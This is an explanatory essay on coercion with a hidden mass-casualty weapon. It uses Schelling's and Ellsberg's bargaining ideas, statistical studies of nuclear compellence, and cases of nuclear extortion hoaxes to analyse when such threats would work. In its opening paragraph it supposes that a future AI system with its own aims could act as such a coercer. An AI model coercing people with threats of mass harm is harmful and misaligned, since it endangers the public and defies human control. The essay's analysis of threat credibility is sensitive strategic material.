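# Coercion with a Hidden Mass-Casualty Weapon

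## What a coercive threat needs in order to work

Coercion means getting another party to do what one wants by threatening harm and withholding it if the party complies. Governments coerce each other with sanctions, blockades and threats of bombing, and the target can usually see the means of carrying out the threat, such as ships offshore, troops on a border or a tested missile. Coercion with a hidden mass-casualty weapon is a largely hypothetical case in which the coercer claims to have a weapon that could kill very many people, and the target cannot confirm that it exists, where it is or whether it is ready. The coercer might be a terrorist group, a state with an undeclared arsenal, a group that lets an AI system plan and run its threats or, in the more distant future, an AI system with its own aims.

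None of these would need a large army, so such a weapon might let a weak actor dictate to a strong one. Whether it would is a question about bargaining, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote about nuclear strategy during the Cold War.

### Taking and coercing

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguishes two uses of armed force. A strong enough army can seize ground, hold it, or disarm an enemy regardless of what the enemy wants, which Schelling calls brute force. Weapons can also be used to hurt people, which gains nothing directly and is useful only if someone changes his behaviour to avoid being hurt. Schelling gives the example of a policeman, who can disable a man with a blow but, to make him walk to jail, needs a hold that hurts until he does.

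Brute force succeeds when an army uses it, while the power to hurt works best when held in reserve. They also differ in that opposing armies can cancel each other out, while one side's ability to cause pain does little to reduce the other's. A weak group that could never defeat a state's forces might therefore still be able to hurt its people terribly, although the state's ability to retaliate affects whether the group would dare.

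A coercive threat works only if the victim expects the harm and can avoid it by giving way. Bargaining also requires that the coercer want the victim's compliance more than the victim's suffering, and that the victim prefer complying to being harmed. Schelling points out that if the victim's pain were the coercer's greatest delight, the coercer would inflict it rather than bargain.

### Deterrence and compellence

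Deterrence is coercion that aims to stop the target from doing something it has not yet done. Compellence, Schelling's term, aims to make the target act, or stop or undo what it is already doing. In *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, Pauly (2025) describes keeping North Korea from invading the South as a deterrent goal and getting it to give up its nuclear weapons as a compellent one. A hidden weapon could in principle back either a deterrent demand, such as "leave us alone", or a compellent one, such as "withdraw your troops by the end of the month".

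Strategists usually think compellence is harder than deterrence. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book, attributes this mostly to who has to move first. A deterrer arranges the situation and waits. If a car is already parked across the road, the oncoming driver has to decide whether to hit it. A driver who wants the parked car to move has a harder task, because he must be going too fast to stop but still leave the other driver enough time to get out of the way. Compellers often deal with this by starting the harm and continuing it until the target yields, as in a blockade. That works only if the coercer can tolerate the action while it lasts and can call it off afterwards.

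A weapon that kills very many people at once is poorly suited to coercion. Schelling argues that someone who holds a large bomb and threatens to throw it unless another person moves cannot make the threat believable until he throws it, "and by then the damage is done". This argument is strongest when the person making the threat must either inflict all of the threatened harm or do nothing.

A compellent demand also needs a deadline, or the target can put off complying indefinitely. It needs a clear stopping point, because "go back" leaves open how far, while "stay where you are" does not. The compeller has to promise in advance that he will not return for a second concession, whereas a deterrer proves his good faith every day that he does not shoot. Complying with a compellent demand is also more humiliating, because everybody can see it. The Soviet Union never had to admit that NATO had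 kept it out of Western Europe, but when it took its missiles out of Cuba in 1962, after an American naval blockade and threats of worse, it could not plausibly claim that it had been about to remove them anyway.

The argument so far rests on reasoning and selected cases, and the comparative evidence is thinner. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, observes that empirical research has paid far more attention to deterrence than to compellence, even though scholars think the two work differently. Their success rates would also be hard to compare fairly, because a deterrent threat that works leaves no event to count. Compellence does fail often, and Pauly (2025), in *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to *The Art of Coercion*, cites a success rate of only 36 percent for the stronger side.

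### The compliance condition

In a March 1959 lecture on how threats work, Daniel Ellsberg, the economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, described a robbery at a New York bank late in 1958. A woman passed a teller a note claiming that she had acid in a glass and two men in the room, and asking for all his fives, tens and twenties. The teller saw a water glass with a colourless liquid in it and about ninety customers, any two of whom might have been the men. He handed over $3,420. Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* reconstructs the arithmetic behind the example.

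Suppose the teller loses 20 on some scale if he pays, 100 if he refuses and she throws acid in his face, and nothing if he refuses and she is bluffing. If he refuses, his average loss is 100 times the chance that she throws the acid. Refusing is therefore worse than paying once that chance exceeds 20/100, or one in five. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk.

This calculation assumes that a teller who pays walks away unharmed, but real victims can be less sure of that. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a coercer needs both a credible threat to punish defiance and a credible assurance of restraint after compliance. The assurance matters because a target that expects punishment either way has little reason to give in.

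One inequality can hold both ideas. It is a simplification, and none of these authors uses it in quite this form. It needs four quantities, all as the target estimates them:

- H is the harm threatened.
- C is the cost of conceding, on the same scale.
- p is the chance that the harm follows a refusal.
- q is the chance that the harm follows even after compliance.

A target that refuses loses p × H on average. A target that concedes loses C for certain and q × H on average. Conceding pays when the first loss is bigger than the second, and rearranging gives the compliance condition:

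(p − q) × H > C

The chance p itself has three parts:

p = e × r × (1 − s)

Here e is the target's belief that the weapon exists and works, and r, called resolve, is its belief that a coercer who really has the weapon would use it after a refusal. Resolve is rarely high by default because, as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) points out, carrying out a threat is normally harmful to the coercer or even irrational. Finally, s is the chance that the target finds or stops the weapon first.

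A target might think there is a 50% chance that the weapon is real (e = 0.5), a 40% chance that a coercer who had it would use it (r = 0.4), and a 50% chance of stopping an attack (s = 0.5). Then p is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.1. In this example, the harm is 1,000 and the loss from conceding is 50.

| H | p | q | (p − q) × H | C | Does conceding pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 60 | 50 | Yes |
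| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 40 | 50 | No |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 50 | No |

The weapon, the demand and the coercer's resolve are the same in the first two rows. Only the target's trust in the promise differs. It is two percentage points lower in the second row, which is enough to reverse the target's decision. In the third row the harm is a thousand times greater, but the coercer has no leverage because giving in does nothing to reduce the danger. Schelling similarly writes that the prospect of certain death may stun a victim but "gives him no choice".

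In the WannaCry attack of May 2017, criminals linked to North Korea encrypted the files on some 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 to release each one. Pauly reports in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* that about three hundred victims had paid after a week, and attributes the failure to the lack of any assurance that payment would bring the files back. Most of those who paid did not recover their files. Some victims presumably had copies or could live without the files, so mistrust cannot be the only reason so few paid, but it is hard to see why many would pay without expecting to get their files back.

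Harm after compliance (q) also requires a real weapon that gets past the target's defences. If e and s are the same whether or not the target gives in, only the coercer's willingness to strike differs. It is 40 percent after a refusal, against 16 percent after compliance in the first row and 24 percent in the second. Better proof that the weapon exists, or a better hiding place, therefore multiplies any gap in willingness but cannot create one.

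A mass-casualty weapon attracts a would-be coercer mainly because a huge H seems to make up for a small p. Ellsberg's threshold shrinks as the harm grows. With H at a million and C at 50, the target should concede if p exceeds q by more than one in twenty thousand. But no government could estimate either chance that finely for a threat with few or no precedents, and if q were larger than p, the same enormous H would count in favour of refusing. The demand may also rise above 50. Sechser's later bargaining model, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* (2018), implies that greater military power tempts coercers to make riskier demands, and so to fail more often. The model concerns armed states, but the temptation looks at least as strong for someone who believes he holds an ultimate weapon.

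The condition leaves out a good deal, including risk aversion. A cautious government may weigh a small chance of catastrophe much more heavily than its expected loss, which works like a larger H and favours conceding when p is clearly above q. Risk aversion does not favour conceding in the third row, where the government that concedes faces the same risk and also gives up what was demanded. The condition also omits the losses from resisting, such as searches, evacuations and public fear, which occur even if there is no attack. If these came to 15, conceding would become the better choice in the second row, with a loss of 110 against 115 for resisting.

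Repeated demands, however, favor refusal, unless C already includes them. In the first row, the target gains only 10 by conceding, so refusing is better if the chance of a second demand of the same size is more than one in five.

A target government also does not have a single set of costs, and Schelling warns that it does not decide as a person does. The people most frightened by a threat may lack the authority to give in, and those with the authority may have a great deal to lose by yielding. C should therefore be the cost to whoever decides, which may have little to do with the cost to the country.

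### What concealment changes

A concealed capability is a usable weapon whose existence, location or readiness the target cannot confirm. It differs from a perfectly secret weapon, which may be devastating in a surprise attack but coerces no one, because nobody suspects it and so e and p are both zero. The coercer has to let the target know that there is a weapon while withholding details that would help the target find it.

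Hiding the weapon lowers s but makes e harder to raise, because evidence that would convince the target may also help it search. Suppose tighter secrecy in the example above cuts the target's chance of stopping the weapon from 0.5 to 0.2 but also lowers its belief in the weapon from 0.5 to 0.3. Then p is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.096, slightly less than before. These numbers are invented, and others would favour the coercer, but hiding a weapon better does not always strengthen the threat.

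Schelling borrows a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who seems to have escaped the problem. The character, a chemist who makes explosives for anarchists in London, walks past the police unharmed with one hand in his pocket on a device that would kill him and everyone near him. The police never see the device, but they know his trade, so e is high, and they cannot seize him without setting it off, so s is low. He says he is protected by "the belief those people have in my will to use the means". But he asks only that the police leave him alone, which is deterrence, and every day without an explosion shows that he is keeping his side of the arrangement. His position would be far weaker if he wanted the government to change a law.

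Concealment also makes the demand harder to explain. The location of the American garrison in West Berlin showed what it was there to defend. A hidden weapon's location cannot show what the coercer wants, so the coercer has to state its demand, the deadline, and what it will not ask for next. Schelling allows that a coercer may stay vague on purpose, to make the target more anxious or less prepared. But a target that cannot tell what would satisfy the coercer has no reason to think that any concession will, and its only assurance comes from a party it knows is hiding something.

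## How often nuclear threats by states have compelled others

Nuclear-armed states have made demands of other governments since 1945, and their record shows what a mass-casualty weapon can achieve when nobody doubts that it exists. In the compliance condition, e is close to 1 for a state with a known arsenal, and s is close to 0 when the target cannot destroy that arsenal. If such a threat fails, the reason is probably a low r (the target's belief that the coercer would use the weapon), a high q (the chance of harm despite compliance) or a large demand.

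Two studies in the January 2013 issue of *International Organization*, a political science journal, examined the question statistically and seemed to contradict each other.

### The case that nuclear weapons do not compel

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, call nuclear weapons "uniquely poor instruments of compellence". They say a compellent threat is more likely to work when the challenger could seize the disputed item by force, and when carrying out the threat would have few bad consequences for the challenger.

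*Nuclear Coercion and Nuclear Skepticism*, a chapter of a 2017 book, gives the example of a dog that attacks a child. The child's mother tells the owner that if he doesn't get rid of the dog that day, she will. He stands to lose the dog either way, so he may as well avoid the fight. A state can't use a nuclear weapon to take what it demands in this way, because the weapon can flatten a disputed city but can't capture it. Using it would also bring sanctions and isolation, and would push other states to arm themselves and align against the user. A government might accept those consequences to survive, but its survival is rarely at stake when it wants a border moved or a policy changed.

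Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) test this in their next chapter, *Standoffs*, using Sechser's dataset of compellent threats from 1918 to 2001. The dataset has 210 episodes, or 242 pairs of challenger and target, because several states sometimes make a demand together. An episode counts only if the challenger demands a material change in the status quo and threatens force, in words or by moving troops. A threat succeeds only if the target meets every demand and the challenger uses no military force. The 1991 Gulf War counts as a failure because Iraq rejected the ultimatum to leave Kuwait and the United States and its allies had to drive it out.

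Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time and other challengers 32 percent. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 percent, against 33 percent in all other cases. After adjusting for the conventional balance, the stakes, past conflict and shows of force, the estimated chance of success was 29 percent for nuclear challengers and 41 percent for others, but the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The figures therefore do not show that nuclear weapons weaken a threat. The conclusion was the same when the analysis used the size of the arsenal, or looser definitions of success that allowed partial compliance or limited force that killed fewer than 100 people on the target's side.

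Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for signs that nuclear states fail more often because they pick harder fights, and found the reverse. Territory or leadership was at issue in 51 percent of nuclear challengers' demands, compared with 72 percent of other challengers' demands. The failures include American threats to recover the crew of the USS *Pueblo* from North Korea in 1968 and the embassy hostages from Iran in 1979. In both cases the target could have released its captives with little material loss, but hardly anyone would have expected a nuclear strike over either crisis. These cases are good evidence that owning nuclear weapons does not help with ordinary demands, but weaker evidence about a coercer whom the target expects to use them.

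### Kroenig's rival finding

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) examined 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states from 20 crises and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to prevail. His argument starts from brinkmanship, the idea that a nuclear crisis is a contest in running risks. A state that can do more damage than its opponent should be willing to run more risk, so its opponent should back down more often.

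Sechser and Fuhrmann disagree with Kroenig partly because they compare nuclear states with non-nuclear ones, while he compares nuclear states with each other. *How worried should U.S. policymakers be about nuclear blackmail* (2014), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that nuclear weapons could be poor tools of coercion in general and nuclear superiority could still matter in the few crises where both sides fear nuclear war.

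The two studies also draw on different cases. Kroenig used the International Crisis Behavior database, and Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 percent of its crises contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers flew in American aircraft to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The database records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither power had demanded anything of the other. The database also does not distinguish wins by threat from wins by fighting. Writing on the blog Duck of Minerva in 2013, Kroenig replied that every dataset has limitations and that this one had "stood the test of time". That is a fair defence of the database as a record of crises, but it does not answer the complaint that most of those crises do not test coercion.

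Whether a threat counts as a success can depend on how it is coded. In November 1956, while Britain and France were fighting Egypt over the Suez Canal, the Soviet premier asked the British prime minister what would happen if stronger states attacked his country with rockets. Britain and France withdrew, and Sechser's dataset records two Soviet successes, but other scholars attribute the withdrawal to other causes. If Suez counted as a failure, the success rate of nuclear challengers would drop from 20 to about 16 percent. In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, Bell and Macdonald (2019) argue that we should expect results to be this sensitive to methods and coding, since nuclear crises do not all work by the same logic.

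### Threats that were actually nuclear

Sechser and Fuhrmann's study and Kroenig's both measure the outcomes of disputes involving a nuclear-armed state, whether or not that state threatened to use its weapons. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) found a nuclear threat in only 12 percent of the pairs with a nuclear challenger in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, and in 17 percent of Kroenig's. Its own list has ten cases since 1945, each with a demand to change the status quo and an explicit or tacit threat to use a nuclear weapon.

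| Year | Who threatened | Target | Demand | Nuclear threat a surprise? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States | Japan | Surrender | Yes | Success |
| 1956 | Soviet Union | Britain, France | Leave the Suez Canal area | Yes | Failure |
| 1958 | Soviet Union | Britain, France, United States | Leave West Berlin | No | Failure |
| 1961 | Soviet Union | Britain, France, United States | Leave West Berlin | No | Failure |
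| 1962 | United States | Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Partly | Success |
| June 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Return to border talks | No | Failure |
| August 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Return to border talks | No | Success |
| October 1969 | United States | Soviet Union, North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | No | Failure |
| 1973 | United States | Egypt | Drop a request for American and Soviet troops | Yes | Failure |
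| 2001–02 | India | Pakistan | Stop supporting cross-border terrorism | No | Failure |

The success rate of three in ten is shaky. Downes and Glaser do not claim that the nuclear threat alone made any of the three targets give way. Two of the failures barely qualify as threats. In October 1969 Richard Nixon put nuclear forces on alert to push Moscow into pressing North Vietnam for peace, but did not make clear what the alert was for. The 1973 message to Egypt only hinted that the two nuclear powers might clash there. Excluding those two cases makes the rate three in eight. Excluding only Japan, where the Americans had already used the weapon, makes it two in nine.

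Downes and Glaser also doubt that a statistical comparison could reveal much about whether the bomb helps a state coerce others. When a strong nuclear state makes a demand, targets that care little about the issue give way early or avoid the dispute altogether, so those that remain are stubborn or well armed. By the time anyone makes a nuclear threat, the two sides are about evenly matched, and arsenal size no longer predicts who will yield. The bomb may therefore have mattered earlier even if the remaining cases show no advantage.

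A government may concede before anyone threatens it, which no dataset would record. Downes and Glaser argue that this is rare because a target would not expect a nuclear threat over a minor issue, historians would notice a major concession, and a target can usually wait for the threat and concede then. Their argument is persuasive about territory but less so about small acts of caution that leave little trace, such as a cabinet never proposing a policy.

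The selection argument does not apply when the target had no idea that nuclear weapons would enter the dispute, since it could not have taken them into account. In these cases, Downes and Glaser expect a large nuclear advantage to help the coercer. A hidden weapon would be such a surprise, but the record is too small to rely on. It contains three clear surprises, one of which was a success, plus Cuba, where Nikita Khrushchev had expected to install the missiles undetected.

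### Russia's threats over Ukraine

Sechser's dataset stops in 2001, and the most prominent nuclear threats in decades have come since then, in the war in Ukraine. In December 2021, with its troops massed near Ukraine, Russia demanded, among other things, that NATO withdraw forces it had stationed in eastern Europe since 1997. NATO refused, so this would probably count as another failed compellent threat by a nuclear state.

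When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Vladimir Putin warned outside powers that interference would bring consequences they had never seen, and three days later he ordered his nuclear forces onto special alert. This was a deterrent threat, and NATO did not send troops to fight. It is hard to say how much the threat contributed, because before the invasion President Biden had already ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine. Western governments also delayed some weapons deliveries, partly because they feared escalation. These delays may be an effect of Russia's arsenal, but a test that counts only full compliance would exclude them.

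Threats aimed at Ukraine itself had less effect. In September 2022 Putin declared four Ukrainian regions Russian and promised to defend Russian territory by every available means. Ukraine kept attacking, and in November Russian troops withdrew from the city of Kherson, the capital of one of those regions. Downes and Glaser argue that a state that has lost strategic territory in a conventional war is less likely to feel bound by the norm against using nuclear weapons, and that the danger of nuclear compellence in Ukraine is significant. Russia lost such territory in Kherson and did not use a nuclear weapon, but it still held a large part of Ukraine and could go on fighting without one. Sechser's dataset excludes demands between states already at war, so extending it to the present would leave out most of this evidence.

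Russia's earlier seizure of Ukrainian land suggests a different use for nuclear weapons. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of the 2017 book, describes the argument that a nuclear state can take territory with ordinary troops and then rely on its arsenal to deter anyone from retaking it. This is brute force followed by deterrence, and it depends on the troops taking the territory first.

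### One hidden weapon and the two conditions

An actor with one hidden weapon and no army cannot take that first step, so it almost completely fails the first condition and can only punish.

Weakness may make the punishment easier to believe, however. Downes and Glaser point out that a target has reason to doubt a nuclear threat from a state that could easily get what it wants with conventional forces. A coercer with no other means does not raise that doubt. They also cite Fanlo and Sukin (2023), who argue that a weak state with a small arsenal is likely to be highly resolved if it stays in a crisis, since otherwise it would have given up sooner. Kroenig's result is less encouraging for a small actor, because one weapon against a nuclear-armed government is extreme inferiority. But his reasoning assumes that the other side can retaliate against the coercer, which may not be true of a scattered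 group.

The second condition depends on what the coercer has to lose. A state with one undeclared weapon would face the same backlash as any other nuclear state, and retaliation it could not match. A group without territory, trade or allies would lose less, though it could still lose its members, supporters and cause. Sechser and Fuhrmann allow that nuclear weapons could give leverage to a challenger whose conventional forces are too weak for its aims, whose stakes are extremely high, or who would now lose much less by using the weapon. They consider such cases extremely rare among states, but a stateless group might fit all three descriptions. The low success rate of nuclear-armed governments therefore does not show that such a group would usually fail.

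Concealment has other disadvantages for the group. Suppose a target faces a known arsenal that it cannot destroy, and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the owner would use it if refused. Then p, the chance that refusal leads to a strike, is 0.05. If the weapon is hidden, and the target thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it is real and a 50 percent chance of stopping it, then r, the chance that the group would try to use it, has to be 20 percent to give the same p. The hidden coercer must seem four times as willing to strike. Having little to lose could supply that willingness, but it could also raise q, the chance of a strike after compliance, because such a group may also risk little by striking after the target complies.

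Almost all the evidence so far concerns states whose arsenals the target knew about. The partial exceptions in Sechser's data are Israel and South Africa, which did not admit to having nuclear weapons when they made their threats. Their threats account for eleven of the 41 failures by nuclear challengers and none of the ten successes. Leaving them out raises the success rate of nuclear challengers to 25 percent, still below the 32 percent for non-nuclear states. These eleven failures are not evidence about coercion with a hidden weapon either, because none of the nuclear threats that Downes and Glaser identify came from Israel or South Africa.

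Japan in 1945 is the closest case to coercion with a hidden weapon, since its government did not know that the United States had an atomic bomb. It learned when the Americans destroyed Hiroshima, and Truman then threatened more such attacks. The United States was by then winning the war with conventional forces, and it dropped a second bomb, on Nagasaki, before Japan surrendered. If a coercer had only one weapon, using it to prove that it existed would leave nothing to threaten with.

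## How a target comes to believe in a weapon it cannot see

Nobody doubts that the United States and Russia have nuclear weapons, but a coercer with a hidden weapon has to raise e, the target's belief that the weapon exists, from near zero. The disclosure problem is that the evidence that raises e may also raise s, the target's chance of stopping the weapon.

### Concealing, claiming and showing

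In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the country comes under nuclear attack. It has not yet told anyone, so the machine does not deter an American general from ordering an attack. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use the film to describe the choices open to a government with a secret weapon. If it says nothing, the weapon deters nobody. If it only announces the weapon, the other side may not believe it, as when one of the film's American generals calls the machine "an obvious commie trick". If it demonstrates the weapon, the other side will believe it but may learn how to counter it.

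The film's machine would have worked just as well after an announcement, but announcing many real capabilities would make them less effective. In the 1960s the United States was good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and it kept this secret because the Soviets could respond by making the submarines quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, and American trackers needed years to recover even part of the ability they had lost.

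*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) explains why governments can usually reveal their nuclear arsenals without weakening them, but cannot do the same with cyber weapons. An enemy that knows all about a government's nuclear missiles still cannot be sure of stopping every one. The Soviet Union was secretive about almost everything, yet it paraded its missiles through Red Square and let satellites photograph its bases. A cyber attack relies on a weakness that the target has not noticed. A warning detailed enough to be convincing reveals what to repair, and a vague warning looks like a bluff. Stuxnet, the malicious software that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

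Showing a missile therefore raises e and hardly changes s, while explaining a cyber weapon raises both. A hidden mass-casualty weapon could be as destructive as a missile, but it resembles a cyber weapon if its survival depends on its location staying secret. Disclosure strengthens the threat only if belief in the weapon (e) grows by a larger factor than the weapon's chance of getting through (1 − s) shrinks, so the coercer gains nothing if e doubles while 1 − s halves.

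But some facts are safer to reveal than others. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft worked but misled it about how they worked. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter them, and Green and Long think the episode may have strengthened deterrence. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, similarly argues that a state can reveal its capabilities while hiding the technical details.

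A hidden coercer would also like to prove that it has a weapon without revealing anything that would help a search, but it is in a much worse position than the United States was. Soviet officials already knew that the Americans had an advanced aircraft industry and a large defence budget, so a hint was enough to make stealth plausible. An unknown group has no such background, so it must provide more evidence to be equally convincing.

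According to *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020), a study of long peacetime rivalries, states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they might be able to duplicate it and when the adversary may be unable to respond effectively. A coercer with one hidden weapon has no duplicate, and the target can respond by searching for it, which any government can at least attempt. The coercer also has less to gain from a partial disclosure. A rival in a decades-long competition can gain prestige and allies by revealing a capability, even if it gives up some advantage in a future war, but a coercer with a deadline needs the target to believe it now.

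A coercer with several secrets can gain some credibility by revealing one. An article on the national security website War on the Rocks suggests that a government could make a cyber threat believable by privately telling its target about one flaw in the target's systems. The target could repair that flaw, but would have reason to believe the government knew of others at least as damaging. This doesn't help a coercer with only one weapon, and if a coercer with several gave one up, the target could study it.

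Gartzke and Lindsay also allow that a cyber threat can still work after it is disclosed if the target has no time to fix the vulnerability. A short deadline might protect a hidden weapon in the same way, but it also gives officials less time to become convinced that the weapon exists. A government that still thinks the threat is probably a hoax is unlikely to change its foreign policy before the deadline.

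### Why a claim alone proves little

Anyone can write a letter claiming to have a bomb. The letter should make the target more confident that the bomb is real only if someone with a real bomb is more likely to send it than a bluffer is. The target can update its odds that the bomb is real by multiplying them by the ratio of the first likelihood to the second. If real holders and bluffers are equally likely to send the letter, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

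The ratio could even be below 1. *Nuclear Terrorism and Rational Choice* (Ellingsen, 2009) concludes from formal models that blackmail is almost never a terrorist's best use of a nuclear weapon. If so, people with real weapons would seldom write such letters, and receiving one would be slight evidence of a hoax. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that vagueness lets weak actors pass for strong ones, and some states have profited from leaving others in doubt. But a target that knows this will discount every vague claim.

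Cameron Reed, a physicist writing in 2013 for the American Physical Society, counts some 350 nuclear extortion threats in the United States since 1970, including threats to attack reactors or spread radioactive material, and says that virtually all were hoaxes. The government's Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST), which draws on scientists from the weapons laboratories, evaluated more than 100 threats and incidents between 1974 and 1996 and sent people out for only about a dozen, according to Richelson's *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996* (2009).

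The extortionists obtained little in six early cases, five of them nuclear. Most of the details come from Reed, Richelson, and Tilden and Boyd's *Nerds, ninjas, and neutrons* (2023), a history of the team by two officials of the agency that runs it.

| Year | Target | Demand | Evidence offered | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Orlando, Florida | Money and safe passage abroad | Two notes and a drawing | Police arrested a 14-year-old boy |
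| 1974 | Boston | $200,000 | A letter | Scientists rushed to search; it was a hoax |
| 1975 | New York | $30 million | A letter and a drawing | The FBI left a fake ransom, which nobody collected |
| 1975 | Union Oil, Los Angeles | $100,000 | A letter | Searchers found no bomb; the FBI caught the author |
| 1979 | Nuclear plant, North Carolina | $100,000 | A vial of stolen uranium | Investigators arrested an employee and recovered the uranium |
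| 1980 | Casino near Lake Tahoe | $3 million | A real bomb made with dynamite | It exploded during an attempt to disarm it |

None of the six seems to have collected any money. The Orlando and New York cases also show that technical detail is easy to produce. An expert thought the Orlando drawing was roughly accurate, but it came from a boy whose return address was an abandoned house where he mowed the lawn. The New York drawing seemed to come from someone who knew some nuclear physics, so officials took the threat more seriously, but its author never came for the ransom or wrote again.

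The government did react to the threats, particularly at first. In 1974 scientists and their equipment arrived at different Boston airports, and the team didn't have the power drills it needed to fit out its rented vans. The embarrassment led to the creation of NEST. The following year about forty people spent three days establishing that there was no bomb at Union Oil, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Unit*. Reacting like this to every letter would have been ruinous, so in 1978 the government set up a programme to judge threats before anyone deployed. Its assessors consider whether the writer seems resolved to act, the device is technically feasible and the plan is practical, and two teams check each other's conclusions. In effect they are estimating e and r, the coercer's willingness to use the weapon if refused, and they have often concluded that a threat needed no further response.

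The record also provides a rough starting point for e. A standard rule of thumb adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If about 350 threats have produced no real nuclear bomb, this rule puts the chance that the next one is real at about 1 in 350, or 0.3 percent. That is probably too high for an ordinary anonymous letter and too low for a message from a group known to have money and scientists. If the message also included something that every real holder could supply but only one hoaxer in twenty could, e would rise from 0.3 percent to a little over 5 percent. The target would still think the threat was probably a hoax, but it might no longer be willing to act on that belief.

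### Why officials cannot ignore a small chance

Even the 0.3 percent looks alarming when the possible harm is large enough. Suppose a successful attack would do 1,000,000 units of harm, conceding would do 50, and the target has a 50 percent chance of stopping an attack. Suppose someone who had the bomb would use it 40 percent of the time after a refusal and 24 percent of the time after compliance. With e at 1 in 350, conceding reduces the expected harm from an attack by about 229 units, more than four times the harm it does. With these invented numbers, the compliance condition implies that a government should give in to a letter that is almost certainly a hoax.

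A government has good reason to reject this conclusion, because conceding would encourage more people to write letters. Five times as many hoaxes, with no increase in real bombs, would cut e to about 1 in 1,750 and the benefit of conceding to about 46, which is less than the cost. The value of e therefore depends partly on how the government has treated earlier claims. Officials can also usually find out more before they decide, and investigating a letter is much cheaper than obeying it. Still, the calculation shows why they can't ignore the letter. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) similarly judges the probability of nuclear terrorism to be low but its consequences enormous enough to call for continued vigilance.

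In October 2001, a month after the attacks of 11 September, an intelligence source code-named Dragonfire reported that terrorists had obtained a ten-kiloton nuclear weapon from the Russian arsenal. The source's reliability was "undetermined", according to Time's *Can We Stop The Next Attack?*, which broke the story in 2002. Time and the New York Times reported that the terrorists planned to smuggle the weapon into New York. But Graham Allison, a former Pentagon official, said in a talk transcribed as *Nuclear Terrorism* (Allison and Myers 2004) that Dragonfire had reported the weapon was already in the city.

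Allison writes that when the head of the CIA briefed President Bush, the questions that followed established that the Soviet arsenal had included such weapons, that it was uncertain whether all of them could be accounted for, and that al-Qaeda could have acquired one and brought it to New York without the CIA knowing. Allison concludes that there was no basis in science, technology or logic for dismissing the report. But this shows only that the report could have been true, and many false reports might pass the same test. Officials were receiving dozens of warnings and threats a day, most of them false. A better reason for taking this one seriously was that it fitted other intelligence, including a Russian general's claim that his forces were missing a ten-kiloton device, though Russia insisted that none of its weapons was missing.

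Allison writes that Vice President Cheney left Washington for a secret site with several hundred officials, who would form a government if a bomb destroyed the capital. Search teams went to New York. McFadden reported in *Tip on Nuclear Attack Risk was Kept from New Yorkers* for the New York Times that the White House told neither the mayor nor the city's police, to avoid causing panic, and that the former police commissioner later called this appalling. After some weeks officials judged the report false. Tilden and Boyd write that the search still went on for almost four years, which they attribute to lingering anxiety about nuclear terrorism at the highest levels of government.

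One doubtful report thus led to an evacuation and years of searching, which is more than any of the American extortionists achieved. It led to no concession because it came with no demand, and a demand would not necessarily have turned the alarm into leverage. An informant may invent things for money or attention, but a coercer benefits directly from being believed, so officials have an extra reason to distrust the same claim when he makes it.

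### Showing something real

In three cases, the person making the threat offered more than words. In one, the employee in North Carolina left a vial of uranium with his letter, and the plant confirmed that some was missing, which ruled out a hoax. He was threatening to send more vials to anti-nuclear groups and the press, which would have caused alarm and embarrassment rather than mass death. But the vial also pointed to his workplace. Analysts correctly inferred from the letter that its author probably worked there and had no technical training, and investigators soon narrowed the list of suspects. He then led them to the rest of the uranium in a nearby field.

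At Lake Tahoe, the extortionist made his threat entirely believable by putting the bomb where everyone could see it. That also let specialists study it for more than 30 hours and let the authorities prevent most of the harm by evacuating the casino and the surrounding buildings. The explosion demolished much of the casino but injured nobody.

The Moscow case of November 1995 came closest to the cyber proposal of giving up one secret to make others believable. Shamil Basayev, a commander of the Chechen separatists fighting Russia, told journalists from the Russian television channel NTV that there was a container of radioactive caesium in Moscow's Izmailovsky Park, and they found it there. The find showed more clearly than any letter could have that Chechen fighters could get radioactive material into the capital unnoticed. It was weaker evidence that they had more, or that they would use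 it. Caesium also can't produce a nuclear explosion, and spreading it could contaminate part of a city but would kill far fewer people than a nuclear bomb.

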